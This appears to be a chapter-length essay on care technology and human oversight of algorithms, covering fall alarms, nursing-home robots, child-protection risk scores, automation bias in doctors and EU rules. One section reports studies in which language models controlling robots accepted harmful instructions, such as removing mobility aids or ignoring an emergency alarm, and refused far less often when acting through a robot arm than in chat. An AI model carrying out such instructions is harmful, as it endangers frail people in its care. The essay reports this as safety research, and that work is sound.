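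Frank may dislike the alarm for other reasons. In the Melbourne trial, patients on wards that eliminated alarms reported that alarms disturbed their sleep less often, though they did not rate their sleep better overall. About a fifth of the patients selected for the questionnaire couldn't complete it because they were away from their beds or too cognitively impaired, so the answers are least informative about people like Frank.

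Stephen and colleagues found that patients in surveys mostly rated alarms as comfortable and unintrusive, while patients in interviews more often described feeling restricted, offended or watched. The interviews are probably the better guide to how patients feel about alarms, since a patient can rate a pad under the mattress as comfortable and still resent the nurse who runs in every time he stands. Some patients set off their alarms on purpose because this brought help faster than the call bell, though it could take a nurse away from another patient.

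Alarms became common in American nursing homes partly because a 1987 law discouraged physical restraint, and homes bought alarms as a kinder alternative. In 2017, according to Stephen and colleagues, the federal Medicare agency classed alarms as a form of passive restraint because residents felt less free to move, and advised homes to limit their use. In one study, 30% of patients and relatives considered an alarm a restraint, compared with 21% of staff. Some Dutch homes used alarms in addition to physical restraints rather than in place of them.

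Several homes have since given up alarms, out of concern that staff were waiting for a noise before attending to someone and in the hope that staff would learn each resident's habits without it. Homes that discussed the choice with residents and families tended to treat falls as less serious than "taking people's freedom away", in the words of one account. That seems a reasonable priority for someone who may live in the home for years. But a patient in hospital for four days after a hip operation might well accept an irritating alarm until she can stand safely.

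### Robots in Japanese nursing homes

Monitoring devices may also reduce restraint, if staff who can check on residents from elsewhere feel less need to confine them. The best evidence on this comes from Japan, where Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka, in *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, compared nursing homes in areas with different subsidies for buying robots. Subsidies vary for reasons that have little to do with any one home, so the comparison helps separate the effect of robots from existing differences between homes that buy them and homes that don't. The comparison is valid only if the subsidies affected staffing only through robots.

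Robots increased employment in care homes in Japan, mainly of care workers and nurses on flexible contracts, and homes found it easier to keep staff. Homes with robots had 3% to 8% more staff, according to Stanford APARC's *Robot Adoption Brings Benefits to Japan's Aging Society*. Regular nurses' monthly wages fell, which the researchers thought was consistent with a lighter burden of care.

*Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, a later study by Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, followed homes over time and recorded which robots they used for which tasks. Homes that adopted robots used less restraint and had fewer pressure ulcers. I Advance Senior Care's *New Study Reveals Using Robots in Nursing Homes Correlates with Higher Employee* reports that the link was strongest for monitoring robots. Some of the link may reflect better management, since a manager who buys monitors to reduce restraint may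 also train staff to avoid it. Shorr's randomised trial found no effect on restraint, but it tested simple bed alarms in a hospital, so both findings can be right.

The same research linked mobility robots, which help residents move about, with more falls. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston suggest that frail residents may have trouble when they use new technology to become more mobile. A home that judged its robots only by falls would get rid of the mobility robots. But if residents fell more because they were walking more, some of them might think the extra walking was worth the risk. To find out whether they were walking more, the home would need to record walking as well as falls.

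In MIT Technology Review (2023), the anthropologist James Wright described more than 18 months of fieldwork in Japan, including time at a nursing home that was trying out three robots: Hug, which lifts people; Paro, a furry robotic seal; and Pepper, a humanoid that helped with recreation. In AAGE's *Relatives and Robots*, he says he spent seven months at the home and calls the attempt to introduce the robots a failure. Staff had to move, clean, start, explain and supervise them. "The care robots themselves required care," Wright wrote in a passage quoted in Asian Robotics Review's *Are Eldercare Robots Ineffective?*

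Wright describes only one home, and his account doesn't really contradict the economists' finding from many, because homes that use robots may need more staff if the robots need tending. How people judge the robots also depends on whose benefit they count. The director judged that none had saved enough labour, but a resident who enjoyed holding Paro for an hour might have judged it differently. Few homes had robots at the time, with about 10% of over 9,000 Japanese institutions in a 2019 survey having introduced one.

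### Deception, control and company

Amanda and Noel Sharkey, who work on robotics and its ethics, set out the main objections in *Granny and the Robots* (2012). They feared that older people would have less human contact, would feel like objects when machines lifted and moved them, and would lose privacy and liberty when machines monitored them and stopped them from doing things. They also thought that companion robots could deceive people and treat them like children. They concluded, however, that careful use of care robots could make older people less dependent.

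Their worry about control fits the evidence on alarms well. Whether their worry about deception applies depends more on how staff use the robot. In *Evaluating a co-developed pet robot intervention and implementation for residents with dementia* (2026), a recreation officer describes bringing out a robotic pet in the afternoon to help a resident sit down because she needed rest. If the resident likes stroking it and staff answer truthfully when she asks whether it is alive, the deception seems slight. But the pet also keeps her in a chair. Because it does this more pleasantly than an alarm, somebody should check now and then whether she would rather be walking.

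The best reply to the Sharkeys is that human help can be intrusive too. Some hospitals require a staff member to stay within arm's length while a patient at high risk of falling uses the toilet. Stephen and colleagues describe a toilet alarm that one hospital tried instead. Most of its staff agreed that the alarm gave patients more privacy (82%) and was safer (88%). Staff opinion alone isn't enough to judge a patient's privacy, but most people would probably prefer an alarm to having someone watch them.

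Robots can also connect residents with their families. *Living with a robot at home* (2026) describes 20 video-call robots in five Canadian nursing homes. Relatives could start a call and steer the robot without help from staff, and residents with dementia did not have to do anything. Staff in *Using a Robot to Address the Well-Being, Social Isolation, and Loneliness* (2025) saw that residents were clearly pleased to see their families on screen, though they wanted to assess each resident's cognition first. A resident who can't work a tablet benefits from a call he doesn't have to answer, but he may have no easy way to decline it. A daughter who would knock at his door in person might not think to do so when she visits by robot. The home could have the robot wait outside until he, or a nurse who can see his face, lets it in.

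### Language models that direct robots

Frank seldom gives clear commands. If he says he is thirsty, a helper should bring him a drink, but robots that match keywords handle such remarks badly. *Multimodal-Language-Model-Driven Interaction and Companionship for Service Robots in Elderly-Care Facilities* (2026) describes 90 spoken trials of a robot run by a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. It succeeded in 84, compared with 44 for a keyword system, which failed every indirect request. The ability to act on almost any sentence is an advantage over rigid rules, but it also means the robot can carry out harmful requests.

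*LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models would accept harmful tasks. A journal published the study in October 2025, according to Robotics 24/7, but the chatbots dated from December 2023. The researchers told each chatbot that it controlled a robot with arms and would receive text descriptions of its surroundings. They then asked it to fill in a table, rating each task on a list as acceptable or unacceptable and saying how feasible it was.

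| Chatbot | Harmful tasks rated acceptable |
|---|---|
| HuggingChat (Llama 2) | 10 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 8 |
| Gemini | 3 |
| Copilot (GPT-4) | 1 |

The only harmful task that all four accepted was taking away people's mobility aids. Nothing in the prompt indicated that the owners had agreed. A care worker may move a walking frame into the corner several times a day, often because its owner asked her to, so the wording alone doesn't prove bad intent. But a careful worker would check first. If a robot tidies Frank's frame away at bedtime, he either stays in bed or tries to walk without it. The robot has then restrained him or made a fall more likely, though nobody intended either.

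The test involved no robot, camera or patient, and the researchers ran each version of the prompt once. They called a model unsafe after a single failure. That is a sensible rule for deciding whether to let a model run a robot unsupervised, but it doesn't measure how often a care robot would do harm.

Newer tests use more cases and more recent models. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) gave 270 harmful instructions to 72 language models, each acting as the controller of a robot in a simulated patient room. One instruction was to ignore a sounding emergency alarm. On average, the models' responses broke medical ethics 54.4% of the time, as judged by another language model. The median was 23.7% for companies' proprietary models and 72.8% for models that anyone can download. Additional medical training did not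 significantly improve the results overall. The study tested only the models' plans. It also turned off extended reasoning where possible, so the models might do better in normal use.

In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) used a simulated robot and a physical one to test seven current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on five unsafe tasks. Most of the tasks looked ordinary unless the model recognised the objects and worked out what could go wrong. The models refused 73% of the requests in text, but only 18% to 25% when they controlled the simulated robot. On the physical robot, they refused 18% of 612 trials with one method of controlling the arms and 41% of 252 with another. Each task had only one wording, and none involved patients. Still, a manufacturer can't assume that a model which refuses a dangerous request in a chat window will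 also refuse it when controlling a robot arm.

The robots in Wright's nursing home did not run on such models, so none of these results describes them. A company selling a care robot could also limit its speed and force, give it a short list of permitted actions, and make it ask before it moves anyone's belongings. Azeem told The Robot Report that AI directing robots around vulnerable people should meet standards at least as high as those for a new medical device or drug. Meeting such standards would mean testing the whole product with those limits in place.

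Such tests should include reasonable orders that the patient doesn't want carried out. A care robot will get these more often than bad orders, but these studies barely examine them and mostly check whether a model refuses a bad order. If a nurse tells the robot to give Frank his tablets and he pushes its arm away, the robot should stop and tell the nurse.

### When capacity comes and goes

Frank can usually follow a short conversation about the alarm at eleven in the morning, but not at three in the morning. English law presumes that he has capacity and requires people to give him all practicable help to decide before they conclude that he lacks it. Staff should ask him at eleven, show him the pad, explain who will come when the alarm goes off, and perhaps have his daughter there. Lawyers call this supported decision-making. His daughter helps him understand and say what he wants, but he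 makes the decision.

Hospital staff generally don't ask older patients' permission before using a bed alarm, according to GeriPal, a blog on geriatrics and palliative care. Stephen and colleagues found that some staff thought it pointless to explain alarms to people with cognitive impairment. Yet these patients did notice the alarms, and some misunderstood what they were for, which an explanation might have prevented.

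Suppose Frank agrees to a sensor by his bed at night and a tracker when he goes out, but refuses a chair alarm during the day. Three months later he keeps pulling the tracker off and can no longer say why he agreed to it. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that the wishes people form while they can still judge their lives as a whole should govern their later care. Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, replied that this could cause distress to the person who exists now for the sake of values he no longer holds. English law makes neither view decisive, and whoever decides for Frank must consider both his past and present wishes. A valid advance refusal of medical treatment can bind his doctors, as Martin's could, but it can't cover a tracker.

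Frank agreed to the tracker to avoid ending up on the main road again, and that agreement should count for a lot. But if he resists wearing it every day, the staff should at least reconsider the decision. They may miss the refusal, because a tracking system will probably record it as tampering or a lost signal, and staff who see a fault will naturally put the tag back on. The home could log each removal as a possible refusal and, after perhaps the third in a week, talk to his daughter about the cause, which might just be that the strap itches.

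Under England's Mental Capacity Act 2005, restricting a person's freedom of movement counts as restraint whether or not the person resists. A carer may restrain Frank only if she reasonably believes that he lacks capacity and that restraint is necessary to prevent harm to him. The restraint must also be proportionate to how likely and how serious the harm is. Stopping him at the edge of a busy road easily meets this test, but keeping him in a chair all day because he might stumble on the carpet probably does not. If the home controls him so closely that he is deprived of his liberty, the home needs formal authorisation. American rules forbid nursing homes from restraining residents for discipline or staff convenience.

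By these standards, the same pressure pad can be acceptable in one home and a restraint in another. A pad that silently alerts a nurse hardly restricts Frank if she walks him to the toilet and back, but it does restrict him if she puts him straight back to bed every time. An inspector should look at what staff do after an alert as well as how many alarms they use. Once staff know he usually needs the toilet at 3:00, one of them could also offer to take him at 2:45.

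## Whether human override corrects the errors of an algorithm

A warning helps only if the person who receives it can judge whether to act on it. Researchers had a rare chance to measure how well people do this in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where county hotline workers decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began giving these workers a risk score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. For some time, a software fault caused the tool to show them some wrong scores.

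### Wrong scores on a child-protection hotline

The score ran from 1 to 20. Two statistical models used official records about the family, including earlier child welfare cases, public benefits and criminal history. One model predicted whether someone would report the child again, and the other whether the child would be living away from home within two years. The worker saw the highest score for any child in the report. If a child scored 18 or more for living away from home, the screen marked the report as a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate it.

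Living away from home is a proxy for danger, and it partly reflects officials' past decisions, as the spending records behind Idaho's formula did.

The fault sometimes made the software read an item in a family's history as zero when it wasn't. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. They used 27,575 records, one for each child in 11,802 reports, from January 2015 to December 2017. They left out reports without a score, reports that the law required the county to investigate, and families already under investigation.

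The workers paid attention to the tool but did not follow its score blindly. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the tool was introduced, probably because the county lacked the staff to investigate more, but they chose different ones. Among reports whose correct score warranted the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

| What the screen showed | Which reports | Share investigated |
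|---|---|---|
| Mandatory label | All | 66% |
| Mandatory label | Those where the label was wrong | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | Those where the score was too low | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | The others | About 30% |

In the last two rows, call workers who saw the same mid-range scores were about twice as likely to investigate a family whose score should have been higher. Social workers then visited these families and opened a case for more than half, compared with 15% of the others in that band, so the call workers had apparently noticed a real difference between the families.

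They were worse at overriding a wrong mandatory label, since they still investigated most of the families who had one. What the caller said probably justified some of those investigations, but the study can't show how many.

Workers investigated the highest-risk reports at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. If a low score made no difference to these reports, it isn't obvious why introducing the tool raised the investigation rate by 13 points. Perhaps the tool prompted workers to look harder at every family's history.

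The wrong scores came from a fault and were not randomly assigned. The fault wrongly replaced recorded information with zeros, so it could only affect families with something on record, and a long record is easy to notice. The workers could also open the original records, and they had learned the job before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. A "correct" score in this study is the one the model would have given with the right data. The study therefore shows that experienced staff can catch data errors when they can see the data, but not that they would notice a poor proxy or a wrong objective.

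### The case for following the formula

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl made the classic argument against relying on human judgement. He reviewed about twenty studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple formulas, on questions such as who would reoffend or recover. The formula did at least as well in nearly all of them.

Meehl allowed an exception to following the formula. If a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and we then learn that he has just broken his leg, it is sensible to disregard the formula. The broken leg is a good reason to do so because it is certain, it almost settles the question, and it happens too rarely for anyone to have included it in the formula. A call worker's sense that a mother sounded cold on the phone has none of these qualities. Meehl worried that clinicians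 would treat far too many cases as exceptions.

Gordon Allport, a psychologist whom Meehl quoted, had a more basic objection. He argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular one does not necessarily have an 80% chance of doing so. He may be right about the individual, but an official who has to decide a thousand cases, and knows nothing else that separates them, will still make fewer mistakes by using the 80% figure.

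Grove, Zald and colleagues later combined the studies of human health and behaviour in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and clinicians did so in only 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two performed about equally well.

These results are a good reason to distrust an expert who claims to beat a tested formula by instinct. They give much less support to a formula that nobody has tested. The researchers could compare accuracy because they knew what had happened to the people, whereas Australia set its home-care levels without following anyone up. They also compared a formula alone with a person alone. An assessor with the power to override starts from the formula's answer and changes it only in some cases, so whether she improves on it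 depends on which cases she picks.

### Counting errors before and after

Suppose an agency uses a rule to decide on care for 1,000 people and gets 100 of them wrong. Reviewers look at every result. They correct 60 of the errors, but they also change 45 results that were right:

100 − 60 + 45 = 85 errors

The reviewers have helped. If they had wrongly changed 90 correct results instead, there would be 130 errors, and the agency would have done better without them, even though they caught the same number of mistakes.

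In general, let *e* be the share of people the rule gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that reviewers correct, and *s* the share of right results that they spoil. Errors fall only if the corrections outnumber the spoiled results:

c × e > s × (1 − e), or s < c × e ÷ (1 − e)

In the example, *e* is 0.1 and *c* is 0.6, so reviewers break even when they spoil 60 of the 900 right results, or 6.7%. They reduce the total number of errors if they spoil 45 (5%) and increase it if they spoil 90 (10%). An auditor can use a simpler version of the test. If every change either fixes a result or spoils one, more than half of the changes have to be right for review to reduce errors.

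A more accurate rule is harder for reviewers to improve. Suppose the agency refines its rule until it is wrong for only 20 people in 1,000. If the same reviewers still correct 60% of the errors and spoil 5% of the right results, they will remove 12 errors and add 49, leaving 57. Although they reduced the errors of the poor rule, they would nearly triple the errors of this one. An argument for override that is sound for a crude points table may therefore fail for a well-tested program.

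But errors don't all do the same harm. Suppose that giving someone too little care is three times as bad as giving too much, so that an excessive award counts as 1 unit of harm and an inadequate one as 3.

| The rule's errors | What reviewers do | Errors | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people get too little | Correct 60, and give 90 others too much | 100 → 130 | 300 → 210 |
| 100 people get too much | Correct 60, and give 45 others too little | 100 → 85 | 100 → 175 |

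The generous reviewers make more mistakes than the rule but cause less harm. They would cause as much harm as the rule only if they changed 180 correct results to wrong ones, three times the number of errors they corrected. The strict reviewers cause more harm than the rule despite making fewer mistakes, and would reduce harm only if they changed fewer than 20 correct results to wrong ones.

The weight of three needs a separate justification in each case. An unnecessary child-protection visit can frighten an innocent family, and too much insulin is more immediately dangerous than too little. When care is scarce, the weight may fall towards one, because hours given to a client who doesn't need them are taken from another client. Similarly, a donor liver given too generously to one patient is unavailable to another.

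### Doctors and wrong advice

Recent experiments on doctors give some idea of the real values of *c* and *s*. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 American clinicians how they would treat patients described in written cases as struggling to breathe. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, or any combination of them. The clinicians handled three cases alone and then six with predictions from an AI model. The researchers deliberately included errors in the predictions for three of those six.

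Where the model was wrong, clinicians who saw its predictions chose the right treatment 50% of the time, compared with 62% for clinicians working alone. A second group saw, instead of the wrong predictions, a message that the model was deferring to them. This partly restored accuracy, but they left out needed treatments more often than clinicians working without AI, especially if they had never used AI at work. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may be the more harmful error for these patients. Some clinicians may have taken the message as a negative prediction, although they had ticked a box to confirm that it meant nothing either way. A system that hands its doubtful cases to people can therefore still influence what they decide.

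An older experiment, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, found a much larger effect. In it, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of the least experienced fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of the most experienced from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers had made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust and then made 12 of the next 40 wrong, a far higher error rate than a hospital would tolerate.

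Counting how often people agree with a wrong machine exaggerates automation bias, because they might have made the same mistake alone. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial that compared pathologists' diagnoses with and without an AI model's prediction. They made 5,264 diagnoses with the prediction in view, and it was wrong in 120 of them. They matched the wrong prediction 93 times, but in 81 of those cases they had also been wrong without help. In the other 12, they gave up a right answer for the model's wrong one.

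The same trial allows a rough test of the override arithmetic. If all its counts use the same standard of correctness, they imply these totals:

| Who decides | Wrong diagnoses out of 5,264 |
|---|---|
| Pathologists alone | 905 (17.2%) |
| Pathologists with the model | 460 (8.7%) |
| The model's prediction, followed every time | 120 (2.3%) |

The pathologists correctly diagnosed 26 of the 120 cases that the model got wrong, but they ended with a wrong diagnosis in 366 cases that it got right, about fourteen times as many. The model helped them a great deal, and their main fault was trusting it too little. This shows that human override can fail badly without any automation bias. It doesn't show that a hospital could do without pathologists, because the trial covered questions the model was built to answer, and ordinary work includes slides that nobody anticipated.

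Other studies point to the same two errors. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology experiment, found clear automation bias in only about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make it more frequent, though there were too few cases to be sure, and the mistakes may have been more severe when time was short. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), doctors ranked answers from two versions of OpenAI's o3 model, one of which could use outside tools and showed the steps it had taken. Doctors distrusted 4.6% of that version's correct answers, compared with 52.9% of the other's, but they trusted wrong answers from the two at similar rates, 23.9% and 27.4%. Some of these rates are based on very few cases, but they suggest that showing a program's work persuades doctors to accept good advice much more than it helps them to spot bad advice.

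Doctors working with AI have not reliably done better than AI alone either. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which the AI gave either the first opinion or the second. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with the usual reference sources, but neither was clearly better than the AI by itself.

The pathologists' poor record doesn't apply directly to home care, because somebody can usually check a diagnosis later but can't check how many hours of help Anna needs. The call workers' good record doesn't apply directly either, so an agency that wants to know whether its own overrides help has to measure their effects.

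### Oversight as cover for a bad system

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and manuals from around the world and found that they rarely cited evidence that human oversight would work. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, fourteen stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

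Much of the evidence he collected suggests that human override doesn't correct an algorithm's errors. American judges who see a risk score often overrule recommendations to release defendants, which keeps more people in jail before trial. They also tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Their overrides lean toward detention, and many may replace a correct recommendation with a wrong one. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it, and explanations can make people trust wrong advice more.

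Green argues that oversight rules can then do harm by making a bad system look safe. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that he would have received the same one without the score. But a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences.

Human oversight also shifts blame from the people who supply and deploy an algorithm to the person who checks its output. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false match by facial-recognition software, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and said that the software hadn't failed, although by his own account it was wrong 96% of the time. The detective should have checked the match, but the chief and the software companies had given him a very unreliable tool.

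This argument about blame is the most persuasive part of Green's case. Allegheny County defended its score by saying that supervisors had "full discretion", and UnitedHealth makes a similar point about its doctors. Such statements may be true, but they don't show that the discretion corrects the algorithm's errors.

Green goes further and says that an agency that expects many overrides should fix its algorithm or stop using it. That is right for a fault that affects a whole group, such as people with dementia in Australia. It works less well for individual problems such as broken legs, which nobody can list in advance, and for people who need care while the agency spends years on a replacement, as Idaho has. Green does not want to leave decisions to machines. Before an agency uses an algorithm, he would require the agency to publish its reasons for using it and its evidence that the proposed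 oversight works, and then to win public approval. He also acknowledges that staff caught many errors in the Allegheny study.

### What reviewers need

The Allegheny workers had the caller's own account and the family's original records. A reviewer who sees only the numbers that went into the formula cannot find a fact it missed, and is likely to combine those numbers less accurately than the formula does. The Australian assessor who smells gas in the kitchen is much better placed to correct the result because she has information that the formula lacks. Agencies could therefore ask reviewers to name the fact that the formula missed. They could also have reviewers write down their own view before seeing the result, which Green lists among the more promising ideas and which would help reviewers keep their skills.

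*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a program more when its answer is harder to verify. A reviewer with four minutes for each file will tend to accept any answer she can't check in that time.

The reviewer also needs the authority to change the result. Allegheny's workers had to ask a supervisor before they could reject a mandatory label, and they still left about a third of those reports uninvestigated. Requiring a supervisor's approval should prevent some bad overrides, but also some good ones. The balance depends on how readily supervisors agree and how long they take. Formal authority is of little use if exercising it hurts the reviewer's career, as it would for a care coordinator whose manager expects her to stay within 1% of the forecast.

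Written reasons for overrides show designers which faults keep recurring. But if only overrides require a reason, staff can save time by agreeing with the algorithm. Requiring a short reason for a random sample of acceptances would make the burden more even.

Another reason audits have to cover acceptances is that changes alone don't show the errors reviewers missed. In the first example, reviewers changed 105 results and accepted 895, of which 40 were wrong. An auditor who looked only at the changes would find that 57% were right and miss those 40 errors. A random sample of 200 acceptances should turn up about nine of them. The auditor should use independent experts who don't know what the formula or the reviewer decided, and should later check what happened to the people. Without samples of both changes and acceptances, nobody can calculate *c* and *s*, and the agency can't tell whether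 the number of errors after review is closer to 85 or 130.

### European rules on oversight

Two European Union laws deal with human oversight. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that another law allows. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in. The weakness of this kind of review is that it reaches only people who ask for it.

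Because the rule covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, an organisation could try to avoid it by having a person approve each decision as a formality. Regulators have said that such approval doesn't count as human involvement, and in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole further. It held that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

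Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, interpret and disregard their results, and stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

| What a reviewer needs | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 |
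|---|---|---|
| Facts the algorithm lacks | The person can supply them when asking for review | No requirement |
| Time | No requirement | "Support", with no minimum time |
| Authority | Regulators' guidance asks for it | Required |
| No penalty for overriding | No requirement | No requirement |
| Recorded reasons | No requirement | Logs of what the system did, but not of the reviewer's reasons |
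| Audits of overrides and acceptances | No requirement | Monitoring of the system, but no sampling of both kinds of decision |

The AI Act is one of the few laws to name automation bias, but it requires only that the system's design help overseers stay aware of it. Since the bias persists despite training and direct instructions to check, awareness is unlikely to be enough. Under the Act, a hospital could appoint a qualified doctor with full authority to overrule a program, give her 200 files a day, and never find out whether her changes helped.

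These duties have not started yet. National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* adds that several countries have not yet appointed the authorities that will supervise some of these systems. The amendment also softened a general training duty, so organisations must support their staff in learning about AI but no longer have to ensure that they know enough.

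Some of the systems that most need oversight may not come under Article 14. The Act's high-risk list includes AI that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits and services, including health care. But the Act does not count software that only carries out human-written rules as AI, so a points table like the one that set Anna's hours probably falls outside it. Article 22 of the GDPR has no such limit, because it depends on whether the decision was automated, however simple the software. An agency could still argue that the decision about Anna's hours was not solely automated, since a human assessor chose the scores, even if nobody had the power to change the total.
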